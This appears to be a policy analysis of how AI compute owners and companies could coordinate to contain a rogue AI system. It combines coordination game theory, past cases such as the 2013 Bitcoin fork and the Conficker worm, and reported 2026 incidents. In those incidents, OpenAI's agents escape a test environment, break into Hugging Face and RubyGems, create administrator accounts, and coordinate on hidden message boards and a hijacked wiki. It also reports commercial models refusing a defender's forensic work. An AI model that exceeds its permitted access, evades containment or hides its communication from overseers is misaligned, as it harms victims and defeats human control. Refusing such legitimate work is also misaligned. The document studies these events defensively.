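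A public announcement avoids this chain. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose two children are both muddy, and their father tells them together that at least one of them is, which both already knew. He asks whether either knows that their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and answered yes, so they must be muddy too. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked this out.

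A rule that everyone learned beforehand can serve the same purpose. Licensed drivers all know what a red light means, and know that the others know, so they don't have to negotiate at each junction. If every owner had agreed to shut down whenever a particular body published an alert, the alert would be enough, as long as they could all see it. Identical warnings sent privately would leave each owner unsure who else had received one.

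### Why more confirmations can make things worse

The generals demand certainty before they act, which no company would. But the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989, using his electronic mail game, that coordination can still fail when the parties accept some risk. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) works through a version with generals that is easy to apply to owners.

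Owner A learns of an emergency, and its computer automatically notifies Owner B. B's computer confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails to arrive, which happens to each one with a small probability e. If A acts together with B, it gains L − c compared with waiting, because it avoids the disaster at the cost of a shutdown. If it acts in vain, it loses k, the cost of a useless shutdown. So A should act if it thinks that B will act with probability p, where

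p × (L − c) > (1 − p) × k

Suppose k is larger than L − c, so that each owner will go offline only if it is more than 50% sure the other will too. If B receives nothing, there is probably no emergency, and B stays online. If A sends its notice and hears nothing back, either the notice failed, with probability e, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, with probability (1 − e) × e. Given A's lack of a reply, the chance that the notice failed is 1/(2 − e), slightly more than half. B would then stay online, so A does too. If B receives the notice but no second message, it reasons the same way about A, and the same argument applies after every further message. Neither owner ever acts, however many messages get through and however reliable the channel is.

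Sending fewer messages solves the problem. If A sends one notice and expects no reply, it can be 1 − e sure that B has received it, where e is the chance that a message is lost. Suppose A would lose ten times as much by shutting down alone as it would gain from a joint shutdown. A then needs to be 91% sure that B has received the notice, so a channel that fails less than 9% of the time is good enough. In the longer exchange, a missing confirmation gave an owner reason to doubt that the other would act, and the last confirmation is always missing.

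The paradox also disappears if owners have enough to gain. If L = 10c and a useless shutdown costs the same as a joint one (k = c), an owner needs to be only 10% sure. After silence, A is still nearly 50% sure that B got the notice, so it would act. But if losing customers to rivals makes a useless shutdown cost nine times as much as a joint one (k = 9c), the confidence needed rises to 50%, and the paradox returns.

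Having more owners also makes it harder to act together. Suppose A notifies 19 others and should go offline only if it is at least 10% sure that all of them received the notice. Everyone who receives it will act, but there is a 50% chance that an owner who doesn't reply never got it. If three owners don't reply, A can be 12.5% sure that all 19 got the notice, which is enough. If four don't reply, A can be only about 6% sure, so it should stay online.

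Small meetings may not help. *Faulty Communication* (Morris 2000) shows that the electronic mail result can hold when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. A conference call with every owner would therefore be better than a chain of calls among three or four. A go-between who informs everyone in the same way can also help. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator does this for two players, who can then coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough.

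Morris and Shin add that commitment can overcome the problem even when the generals' interests differ. If both can bind themselves to a plan before sending any messages, they almost always attack together when they should. Without that commitment, each reconsiders when it is time to act, and the doubts return.

### What deadlines, retries and clocks can do

Owners must all switch off before the system can move, but they don't have to do it at the same instant. Halpern and Moses define a weaker kind of common knowledge, in which everyone learns a fact within a fixed window of time and knows that the others will too. If owners must all shut down within ten minutes of one another, a broadcast channel that is certain to reach them all within a ten-minute span is enough. Repeating a message also helps. If each attempt fails one time in ten, three independent attempts all fail only one time in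 a thousand.

Retries help less against an attacker that deliberately blocks messages. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies parties who have a fixed number of message rounds, R, and face an adversary that can delete any message but cannot read it. No fixed rule can guarantee that the parties make the same decision, but a rule that uses chance can get close. One party secretly draws a number from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Each party counts how many layers of "everyone knows that everyone knows" it has reached, and acts if its count is at least the secret number. The counts never differ by more than one, so the parties make different decisions only if their counts differ and the secret number equals the higher count. The probability of this is at most 1/R.

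With six hours to act and 15 minutes for each round, owners would have 24 rounds and a worst-case risk of a split decision of about 4%. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no method can guarantee a lower risk. But in this result, owners who all fail to act count as having agreed. An attacker that blocked every message could still keep all the owners' compute online, unless they had agreed beforehand to treat silence as a reason to shut down.

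Even a short delay in communication can stop willing owners from acting together if none of them wants to go first. Morris and Shin consider generals who lose more for each second they attack alone than they gain for each second they attack together. Messages arrive either instantly or after a short delay, and the generals' clocks are not synchronised. Each general therefore wants to wait until he is fairly sure the other has begun. No pair of starting times satisfies both, so neither ever attacks. Data centres already keep their clocks closely synchronised, so owners could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance to shut down at the next full hour after a public alert.

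### How fast owners decide and how fast agents move

Many organisations do not know how quickly they could stop even their own AI systems. In a poll by ISACA, an association of security and IT-audit professionals, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought it could do so within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer (*Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026*, 2026). Only 12% reported regularly testing shutdown or override procedures, according to Norton's *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have* (2026). Many of these organisations probably use AI without owning much compute, and a large cloud provider should be faster. But the provider would still have to decide whether to act, and in a stag hunt that decision depends on whether it expects the others to act.

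AI agents can organise themselves quickly. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that more than 50 agents found the board within hours of its creation and that about 1,200 used it over the following days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents could post information and divide up work on the board, but the owners of the machines they passed through had no shared place to do the same. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have since reported similar incidents, according to The Indian Express's *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face* (2026).

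SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers in a campaign of roughly 108 hours. That is about 160 actions an hour, though many may have done little harm. The campaign lasted more than four days, which left time for many phone calls, so slow decisions were probably not the main obstacle in this case. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's staff had already found and patched the agents' earlier route to the internet, but had not understood what it meant.

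The faster an attack, the less time owners have to wait for one another. Suppose 20 owners each need 30 minutes to decide, and each starts only after seeing the previous one shut down. The last would shut down after ten hours, but if they all decided at the same time, they would finish in half an hour. If the AI system needed six hours to set itself up on new machines, the last eight owners to shut down in sequence would be too late.

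## Emergencies in which independent operators of computers did and did not act together

In similar emergencies in the past, the operators of two cryptocurrency networks acted together within hours, and a coalition of security firms and internet registries held off a computer worm for months. In a slower case, the operators of about a quarter of tested internet networks still do not take a simple step that would protect all the other networks, some 26 years after engineers recommended it.

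### Bitcoin's split ledger, March 2013

Bitcoin has no central operator. Computers called miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger, the blockchain, and earn new bitcoins for each block they add. Many miners join pools, which combine their computing power and divide the rewards. If two versions of the ledger exist, each machine follows the one that took more computing work to produce, as long as that version is valid under the rules in the machine's own software.

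On 11 March 2013, a Bitcoin miner produced a block that version 0.8, the newest software, accepted and many older copies rejected. *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013) traced the problem to a database limit in the older versions that had accidentally become a rule about which blocks were valid. The ledger split in two, with around 60% of mining power on the version 0.8 chain. Until the split ended, a buyer could pay a merchant on one chain and keep the same coins on the other.

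Going back to the old chain was much easier than getting everyone onto version 0.8, because version 0.8 accepted both chains. The old chain was "the only chain every client out there will accept", as the developer Wuille (2013) wrote in an email that night. Only a majority of the mining power had to return to it, and the remaining machines would then follow automatically. The old software was already displaying a warning that users might need to upgrade, but upgrading everyone was a weakest-link task, since the split would have lasted until every miner on the old software had upgraded or shut down.

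They worked this out in a public chat room. According to *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, an annotated log from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the split had begun about an hour before anyone recognised it.

| Minutes after a developer named the problem | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | Mt. Gox, a large exchange, stops importing new blocks |
| 12 | An email warns other developers but wrongly suggests upgrading |
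| 16 | A developer points out that all versions accept the old chain |
| 37 | BTC Guild, a large pool, offers to switch back |
| 39 | The lead developers agree |
| 61 | An alert to every Bitcoin client tells miners to stop using version 0.8 |
| 83 | A public post gives instructions and says that BTC Guild is switching |

The old chain overtook the new one about six hours after the split, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork*. The miners on the new chain lost the rewards for 24 blocks at 25 bitcoins each, a total of 600 bitcoins, worth less than $30,000 at the time. BTC Guild and another pool, Slush, gave up some of those rewards by switching to the old chain. One payment company also lost $10,000 to a customer who spent the same coins twice to prove it was possible.

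BTC Guild's size mattered most. It had between 20% and 30% of all mining power, so it could bring the new chain's share below half by leaving, without having to trust any other pool. Princeton CITP points out that switching may also have been in its own interest, because if the old chain was going to win anyway, any more blocks mined on the new one would be wasted work. Once BTC Guild announced its decision, every other miner had the same reason to switch. If thousands of small miners had held that power instead, each would probably have waited for the others.

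Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thought that if the developers had done nothing, Bitcoin would still have carried on, with some inconvenience to people on the old software. Princeton CITP disagrees because the split could have lasted days, giving thieves time to exploit it.

The developers were also lucky that the right people were online, which Andresen lists among the things that went right. One pool's operator had to board a plane within 20 minutes, and another pool had nobody available for about an hour. Afterwards the developers checked that everyone able to send alerts had the others' contact details and that these people covered enough time zones. They also scheduled a weekly test alert on a practice network.

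### The halt of BNB Smart Chain, October 2022

BNB Smart Chain is a blockchain closely linked to Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. A small group of validators confirms its transactions. On 6 October 2022, attackers exploited a flaw in its bridge, a tool for moving tokens between blockchains, and obtained 2 million of the network's BNB tokens. They were worth about $570 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Binance linked blockchain hit by 570 million crypto hack* (2022). The attackers then began moving the money to other blockchains, where BNB's validators could not stop it.

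The organisers of BNB Smart Chain decided to halt the whole chain. BNB Chain (2022) wrote that it had contacted validators "one by one", and that their number (26 active, 44 in total) and their spread across time zones delayed the closure. The chain stopped at around 22:00 UTC, according to Vumetric's *Binance robbed of $600 million in crypto-tokens* (2022). cryptonewz's *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022) reported that it resumed at about 06:40 the next morning, after validators had begun installing an update that froze the attackers' accounts.

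About $100 million had left the chain by then, so more than four-fifths of the tokens stayed within the validators' reach. But every user lost access to the network for nearly nine hours, and the validators lost that night's fees. Because the validators earned their fees in BNB, though, they also had a direct interest in protecting its value.

It is less clear how independent the validators were. Fortune's *Binance Smart Chain halts after exploit* (2022) quotes a message in which Binance's chief executive announced both that the company had asked all validators to stop and that the problem was contained. A request from the company at the centre of a network probably carries more weight than a request from one cloud provider to another. The case is better evidence about communication, because contacting the validators separately took time while money was leaving, even though there were only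 a few dozen of them and it was obvious who should call them.

### The Conficker worm, 2008–2009

The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008 onwards. Each day, infected machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to fetch new instructions from them. The worm's unknown author could take control of the machines by registering any one of those addresses. Researchers soon worked out how the worm generated its lists, so defenders could prevent this by registering or blocking every address first.

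Only the registries, which manage domain endings such as .com, could do this on the scale needed. The early versions of the worm used eight endings, and three companies managed five of them. China's .cn operator, which has strong ties to the government, agreed quickly once a local holiday ended.

In late 2008, the security firm FireEye had tried to cut off another network of infected machines, called Srizbi, by registering addresses, but it could not afford to continue, and the network's operators regained control after about two weeks. Against Conficker, ICANN, the body that coordinates the world's domain names, waived its registration fees, which it had never been asked to do before. Most cooperating registrars also charged nothing, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report for the US Department of Homeland Security. The effort mainly required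 labour, and many members worked nights and weekends on top of full-time jobs.

Most of the early members already knew each other. They set up a mailing list on 28 January 2009, more than two months after the worm appeared, and many of them met a few days later at a conference in Atlanta on a related subject. When they announced the group publicly on 12 February, they had already registered every address on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

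Four days later, defenders found a new version of the worm that could receive updates without using the listed addresses. A larger rewrite followed within weeks, and from 1 April it would generate 50,000 addresses a day across 116 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries.

ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency, and it improvised with the contacts it had. Some registries said they needed court orders to block addresses that somebody already owned, and a few said that domestic rules prevented them from helping at all. One accused ICANN of threatening it. But the vast majority cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every address.

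The author got around the blockade a week later, when infected machines passed an update directly to one another. The update installed software for sending spam and selling fake virus protection. The group had also missed addresses that it should have registered on 10 and 17 March, and more machines upgraded to the new version. The members were volunteers, and nobody had the authority to enforce assignments. One member called the group "a coalition of the willing" and said that people would have quit if anyone had tried to force them.

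Rivalry caused friction but did not break up the group. Many members sold competing security products, and a press report that named two firms before the joint announcement led to accusations that the two were taking credit for everyone's work. The group kept its shared data at Georgia Tech, which the companies saw as neutral. By late March the main mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. About a dozen people then made the main decisions on a smaller list.

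The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the group that ran the effort, and nearly all of them thought it had kept the author from gaining control of the infected machines. This is limited evidence, because they were judging their own work and also reviewed a draft of the report. The author also does not seem to have tried very hard to gain control. Cleaning up the infected computers went much worse, and at least five million remained infected. The cleanup would have involved millions of owners. Some firms could charge individual internet providers for help, but no one had a business model for cleaning up the internet as a whole.

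The defence also had no natural end. ICANN (2010) described nearly a year of containment, and some national registries eventually said they would stop helping. One participant thought that Zeus, another piece of malware, had grown so large because everyone was busy with Conficker.

### Forged sender addresses

Every packet of data on the internet carries a sender address, which the sender can forge. An attacker can put a victim's address on requests to many servers, so that their replies all flood the victim. A network can stop its own users from doing this by dropping outgoing packets whose sender addresses do not belong to it. This filtering protects other networks, but the network that does it can still receive forged packets from everybody else.

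Since 2005, the Spoofer project has measured how many networks filter out forged packets. Volunteers install a program that tries to send forged packets to the project's servers, now run by CAIDA, a research group at the University of California, San Diego. In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues found that 25.2% of the networks tested in the year to August 2019 let at least some forged packets out, and that filtering had not measurably increased in a decade. In the year to November 2026 the figure was 26%, or 202 of 777 networks, according to CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*. Volunteers' networks are not a random sample, but similar tests seven years apart show no sign of progress. *Martians Among Us* (2025) found that a related failure was clearly becoming more common, with more networks passing on packets whose sender addresses should never appear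 on the public internet.

Luckie and colleagues tried or examined several ways of persuading operators to filter:

- They sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test. The emails had no measurable effect on outgoing filtering.
- From April 2018 they named such networks each month on operators' public mailing lists. The number of fixes they detected rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month.
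- Members of MANRS, an industry initiative for better network security, did no better than others. In tests that probably came mostly from visitors to their networks, 25% could send forged packets, compared with 22% of networks generally.
- A US research funder encouraged applicants for network grants to address filtering, again without an observable effect.

Publicity therefore helped, but for every block of addresses that an operator fixed, the researchers found about 13 with no sign of a fix. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026), which covers the United States and Canada, lists Level 3, a large backbone network, among 26 networks with problems. Spoofer first detected a problem there in March 2016.

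Free riding is a natural but partial explanation, and monitoring is unusually hard because a network's filtering can only be tested from inside. Free riding does not explain why at least two-thirds of tested networks also failed to block incoming packets with source addresses forged to look internal, since blocking them would protect the network itself. Many operators lack the time or knowledge to maintain filters, and some wrongly believe theirs are complete. Luckie and colleagues conclude that equipment makers should turn filtering on by default, so that networks are protected even if their operators do nothing.

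Many cloud companies sell protection against floods of traffic. But according to one anecdote, when the US government considered requiring filtering in its technology purchasing rules, cloud providers asked it to drop the requirement because it was "too hard to implement".

### What separates success from failure

| | Bitcoin | BNB Smart Chain | Conficker | Forged addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
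| Operators needed | One large pool could tip the balance | 26 active validators | Registries for 8 domain endings, later 116 | About 65,000 networks in 2019 |
| Concentration | High | High | High at first, then low | Low |
| Shared stake | Strong: rewards paid in bitcoin | Strong: fees paid in BNB | Moderate: trust in the domain system | Weak |
| Existing channel | Public chat and an alert system | Individual contacts | Personal contacts, then mailing lists | Operators' mailing lists |
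| Can others see who complied? | Yes, from the blocks | Yes, from the blocks | Yes, by looking up each address | Not from outside |
| Time | About an hour to respond, six hours to recover | Halted the same day | Two months to organise, then months of upkeep | Unfinished after 26 years |

The number of operators does not explain the outcomes by itself. Registries in more than 100 countries blocked Conficker's addresses, although they had little money at stake and ICANN barely knew how to reach some of them. Their task was cheap and clearly defined, and the defenders checked the results every day. Filtering is also fairly cheap, but few people can see whether a network does it.

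A communication channel was also not enough without incentives to act. Network operators have had mailing lists for decades, and Spoofer's reports now go to those lists every month. Where the incentives were already good, as with BNB's validators, a better channel could have saved time.

There are only four cases, and they differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which factor matters most. The problem of forged addresses is also less urgent than the other three, because networks have no deadline for acting on it. Some operators who neglect a filter for ten years might still respond to an emergency.

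### How AI compute compares

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated enough to resemble the successful cases. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI chips, which is close to the share of mining power BTC Guild used to end the Bitcoin split. But BTC Guild could end the split because Bitcoin's software makes every machine follow the majority. If Google shut down its chips, nothing would make other owners' machines shut down too.

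The largest owners would probably be easy to reach. Microsoft, now one of the five largest American owners, led the Conficker group in its early weeks. The many small clouds and private owners are more like the national registries, which ICANN had to track down one at a time, but ICANN had a complete list of the registries and there is no such list of these owners.

Competition would probably hinder coordination among AI developers more than it did in the earlier cases. Rival antivirus firms worked together against Conficker, but blocking an address didn't send any firm's customers to a competitor. When BNB Smart Chain halted, it stopped for all validators at once, so none could profit by staying online. An AI developer that suspended its service alone could lose customers to competitors that kept theirs running.

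AI companies would also lose much more. The miners on Bitcoin's abandoned chain lost a total of less than $30,000 in new coins. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would lose about $66 million in an interruption as long as BNB's. AI companies also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, but miners and validators earned their income in the currency that was in danger. Bitcoin's price fell by 25% while the chain was split, which gave every miner an immediate reason to want the split to end.

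Blockchain operators also share a record that shows them which chain is growing and whether the network has stopped, and BNB's validators could freeze stolen tokens by changing their software. Owners of AI compute have no such record, and some of the steps they might take, such as isolating a tenant, are as hard to see from outside as a network's filtering. The owners also could not use a software update to freeze a copied model running on machines they did not control.

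The biggest difference between these emergencies and one involving AI may be how quickly the adversary can react. Bitcoin's problem was a bug, so the developers could discuss their plan in public without making it easier to defeat. Conficker's author responded to the defenders, but took days or weeks to produce each new version, which gave the defenders time to recruit more registries. AI agents can change their approach within hours, and if they had access to a company's internal messages, they might learn of a shutdown before it began. The Conficker group was able to move its decisions to a more private mailing list partway through the crisis, but owners facing an AI system might not have time to do the same.

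## Finding out that several companies face the same incident

When Bitcoin's ledger split in 2013, the developers took about an hour to notice, and from then on they could discuss the problem in one chat room. OpenAI and Hugging Face, by contrast, investigated separately when OpenAI's agents left the environment of an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The two companies realised they were looking at the same incident only a week after the break-in had ended.

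### From break-in to recognition

The agents' attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. Its staff could tell that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. But according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they did not know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a commercial service or an open-weight model.

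OpenAI read the announcement and got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had reached any of its data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates this first contact to 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI at a security conference. The written report is probably more reliable, but whichever date is right, the conversation did not reveal the connection.

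On Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders traced it to a security test and stopped the runs in progress, but had not yet found a link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already revoked two of those credentials because it had found that its attacker had them. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

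So the companies made the connection 11 days after the attack began and three days after their first contact. If Hugging Face already had the server's address on 17 July and had mentioned it, OpenAI could probably have recognised its own machine that day. But OpenAI had asked only about its data, and a company answering that question has little reason to share its evidence. Even an investigator who knew the server was OpenAI's might have assumed OpenAI was another victim, since attackers often work through machines they have broken into.

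The break-in was already over by 13 July, but recognizing the shared incident faster after that date could have stopped the test several days sooner, before the agents did more inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders eventually removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created there.

OpenAI also needed time to find everything it had to switch off, even though it was a single company with full authority over its own machines. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of unreleased models behind the attack. It then found another version still in light use and shut that down on 29 July, nine days after making the connection. By then OpenAI had cut the test environment's access to the internet, so shutting down the last version was less urgent.

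### What each party could see

The incident touched at least three other companies. The evidence listed for them here is an inference from their roles.

| Party | Part in the incident | Evidence it had |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ran the agents | Records of the agents' work, and an alert from 19 July |
| Hugging Face | Main victim | The intruders' actions, the stolen credentials, an OpenAI server's address, the storage account |
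| "Organization 1", which OpenAI does not name | Hosted the storage account | Someone using a customer's account with a working credential |
| Modal, a cloud platform | Hosted a customer's unprotected program, through which the agents worked | Traffic to and from that program |
| JFrog, a software maker | Wrote a tool that OpenAI ran on its own machines | Only the flaws that OpenAI reported to it |

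Modal and Organization 1 each had activity on their machines that could easily have looked like ordinary customer use. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its platform, so it may have had no reason to raise an alarm. Forlini reports that OpenAI later counted four accounts at four outside services that its agents had broken into, and that it promised to notify the services directly.

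Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its own evidence. It first gave the work to leading commercial models, which refused much of it because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. According to Forlini, these were Anthropic's models. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what it says would usually take days. A compute owner that wants to compare evidence quickly should choose and test a model for the job before it needs one.

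Three days from first contact to recognition is quick compared with the RubyGems case. On 11 May 2026, agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a repository for sharing Ruby code, which had to pause new registrations. OpenAI did not confirm that the agents were its own until September, after three outside researchers had published their findings, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. RubyGems found no evidence that the agents' attempts to steal credentials had succeeded, and it could not determine whether AI agents had made the packages.

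Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, which was a clue from the start. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, offers two explanations for OpenAI's four months of silence. Either it still could not find the attack in its own records after the events of July, or it found the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. If the first is right, a developer may need outsiders to tell it what to look for, even when it holds all the records.

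### Telling other companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, separates three activities in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of warnings and lessons among companies, researchers and governments. It does not depend on any particular event.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. The law usually requires it.
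- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it in real time. The affected developer's own staff usually lead it.

OpenAI and Hugging Face needed something between these. They had to compare evidence as quickly as in incident response, but incident response involves the affected parties, and OpenAI did not yet know it was affected.

The Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to tell each other about weaknesses in AI models, threats to those models and dangerous capabilities. The participants so far are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include four of the five largest American owners of AI compute, directly or through a subsidiary, so a warning could reach the owners of a large share of the world's chips. Members share information continuously, with no fixed deadline for any one warning.

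In July the agreement would not have connected the two investigations, because Hugging Face does not take part, and neither do Modal and JFrog. The Forum wants to bring in other frontier AI companies, but an expansion limited to frontier developers could still leave out Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models, and Modal, which rents out computing.

Some older industries have information-sharing centres open to the whole sector. American banks set one up in 1999, and electricity companies have another. A member under attack sends the centre technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacker's machines. The centre removes the member's name and forwards the traces, often within hours. The other members then search their own systems for the same traces. The White House proposed a similar centre for AI in July 2025.

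Of all these channels, a sector centre would probably have helped most in July. OpenAI could have recognised its own server's address within seconds if a computer had been checking incoming traces against a list of its servers. If Hugging Face had found the address and sent it to the centre by 14 July, OpenAI could have learned of the problem five days before its own alert. This assumes that both companies were members and that Hugging Face picked out the address from thousands of other events. The Forum warns that sharing too much without context buries the useful warnings.

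A centre also reduces the communication needed to compare evidence. Twenty companies would need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 conversations to compare evidence in pairs, but only 20 reports if each company reported to a centre.

A newer proposal covers incidents caused by AI agents specifically. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, has drafted rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would report any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, even if it did so by mistake. They would have to:

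- notify affected organisations as soon as possible
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days
- publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where appropriate
- report on repairs within 90 days.

A reporting deadline of four business days would have been too late to help the companies find the connection. If the four days had started with OpenAI's alert on Sunday 19 July, its report would have been due on Thursday 23 July, three days after the companies worked out the link themselves. The duty to notify affected organisations sooner would not have helped either, because OpenAI did not know that Hugging Face was affected.

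SAFE's rule on near misses, which would require members to report some of them, looks more useful. The agents had an earlier route to the internet, which OpenAI closed before the attack. A prompt report on that route could have helped other companies know what to watch for.

One channel between companies already worked. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws it finds to software makers, and OpenAI did tell JFrog about the flaws its agents had found. But the maker of flawed software is easy to identify because its name is on the product, whereas Hugging Face had no comparable way to find out whose agents had attacked it.

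### Telling regulators and the public

Reporting laws mostly require a company to inform a government after the company has discovered its own part in an incident. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public or to other companies.

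If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI learned of its agents' role, the report would have been due on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public announcement. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents largely by physical injury or catastrophic risk, so it is doubtful whether the July break-in qualified.

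The EU's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, is faster. It covers many cloud and data-centre companies and requires them to send an early warning to a national authority or response team within 24 hours of noticing a significant incident. A team that received warnings from both the source of an attack and its victim could connect them, but in July only the victim noticed anything in the first week.

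Deadlines of several days are reasonable for oversight, since investigators need time to establish the facts. The Forum warns that very short deadlines can lead companies to file unreliable reports, and that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to respond. But if an AI system needs six hours to set itself up on new machines, a report after five days would take 20 times as long as the setup.

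Some worrying events also fall outside the legal definitions. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web notes that this was neither clearly a security breach nor clearly a serious harm under the EU code. Reuters revealed the episode in early September, and OpenAI then promised its own disclosure framework.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case in which a model behaved contrary to its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The safety and alignment teams then investigate whether the case affected anyone outside the company and consider whether to make it public. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days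 and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify other companies, have no fixed timetable.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said the Hugging Face break-in would have been one of the complex cases. So the framework would have set no deadline for it. Even the six-day target, counted from 20 July, would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 28 July, a week after it actually spoke. The process also starts when an employee notices something, and nobody at OpenAI had noticed enough to start it before 19 July.

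The framework could still help with future incidents, because regular reports on minor cases would show other companies how agents tend to misbehave and help them recognise the same signs on their own systems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI hopes the framework will lead to common standards and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. For now the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish.

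### One procedure for everyone involved

Simon (2026) points out in *The Crowd in the Machine* that a framework one company writes for itself does not bind the other companies in an incident. Simon, who works in Microsoft's security division and has studied how people communicate in disasters, wants laboratories, cloud providers and regulators to agree on a common procedure. It would define which incidents to report, require companies to preserve the evidence, and settle in advance how independent investigators would access it. He has argued elsewhere that large cyberattacks on states also need a designated coordinating authority.

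His model is a procedure for using social media in a disaster, which emergency responders from Israel and Jordan developed together. They also worked together in a simulated earthquake. The example is encouraging because the responders belonged to separate organisations in two countries and nobody could order them all to cooperate. But they knew from the start that they faced the same earthquake.

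Simon's main concern is how companies disclose and investigate incidents afterwards, and he sets no deadlines. In July, preserving evidence and giving investigators access would have improved the later accounts, but the discovery would have come no sooner. It might have come sooner with a coordinating authority, if Hugging Face had sent the authority its evidence and the authority had asked AI developers to check it against their own records. To be useful in an emergency, the procedure would need to name whom to call and require an answer within an hour or so.

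OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, and the conversation stayed within that relationship. A standard set of questions could have widened it to cover which outside servers and accounts appeared in the attack, and whether any of them belonged to the company that was calling. Whenever another company announces an attack by AI agents, every developer testing agents could also search its own records before assuming that its own agents weren't involved.

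### Why companies hold information back

The delay in July came more from companies not knowing what had happened than from reluctance to disclose it. Hugging Face announced the intrusion within days of detecting it, and OpenAI announced its role a day after finding the link. Reluctance played a larger part in the case of the German wiki. OpenAI officials knew about it and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It denied to Gizmodo claims that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

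Liability is one reason for a company to stay quiet, because admitting to a victim that its agents did the damage also tells the victim whom to sue. SAFE would not protect members from the legal consequences of what they report. An Nvidia executive told Axios in August that there had been "very little pushback" against the proposal, but at that point supporting the draft had no consequences for companies.

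The executives behind SAFE say they modelled it on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems, but that system does protect people who report. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and NASA removes the names from the reports. Without similar protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as the rules allow. The Forum similarly warns that companies would tell an information-sharing group less under rules where joining it can trigger a duty to report to regulators.

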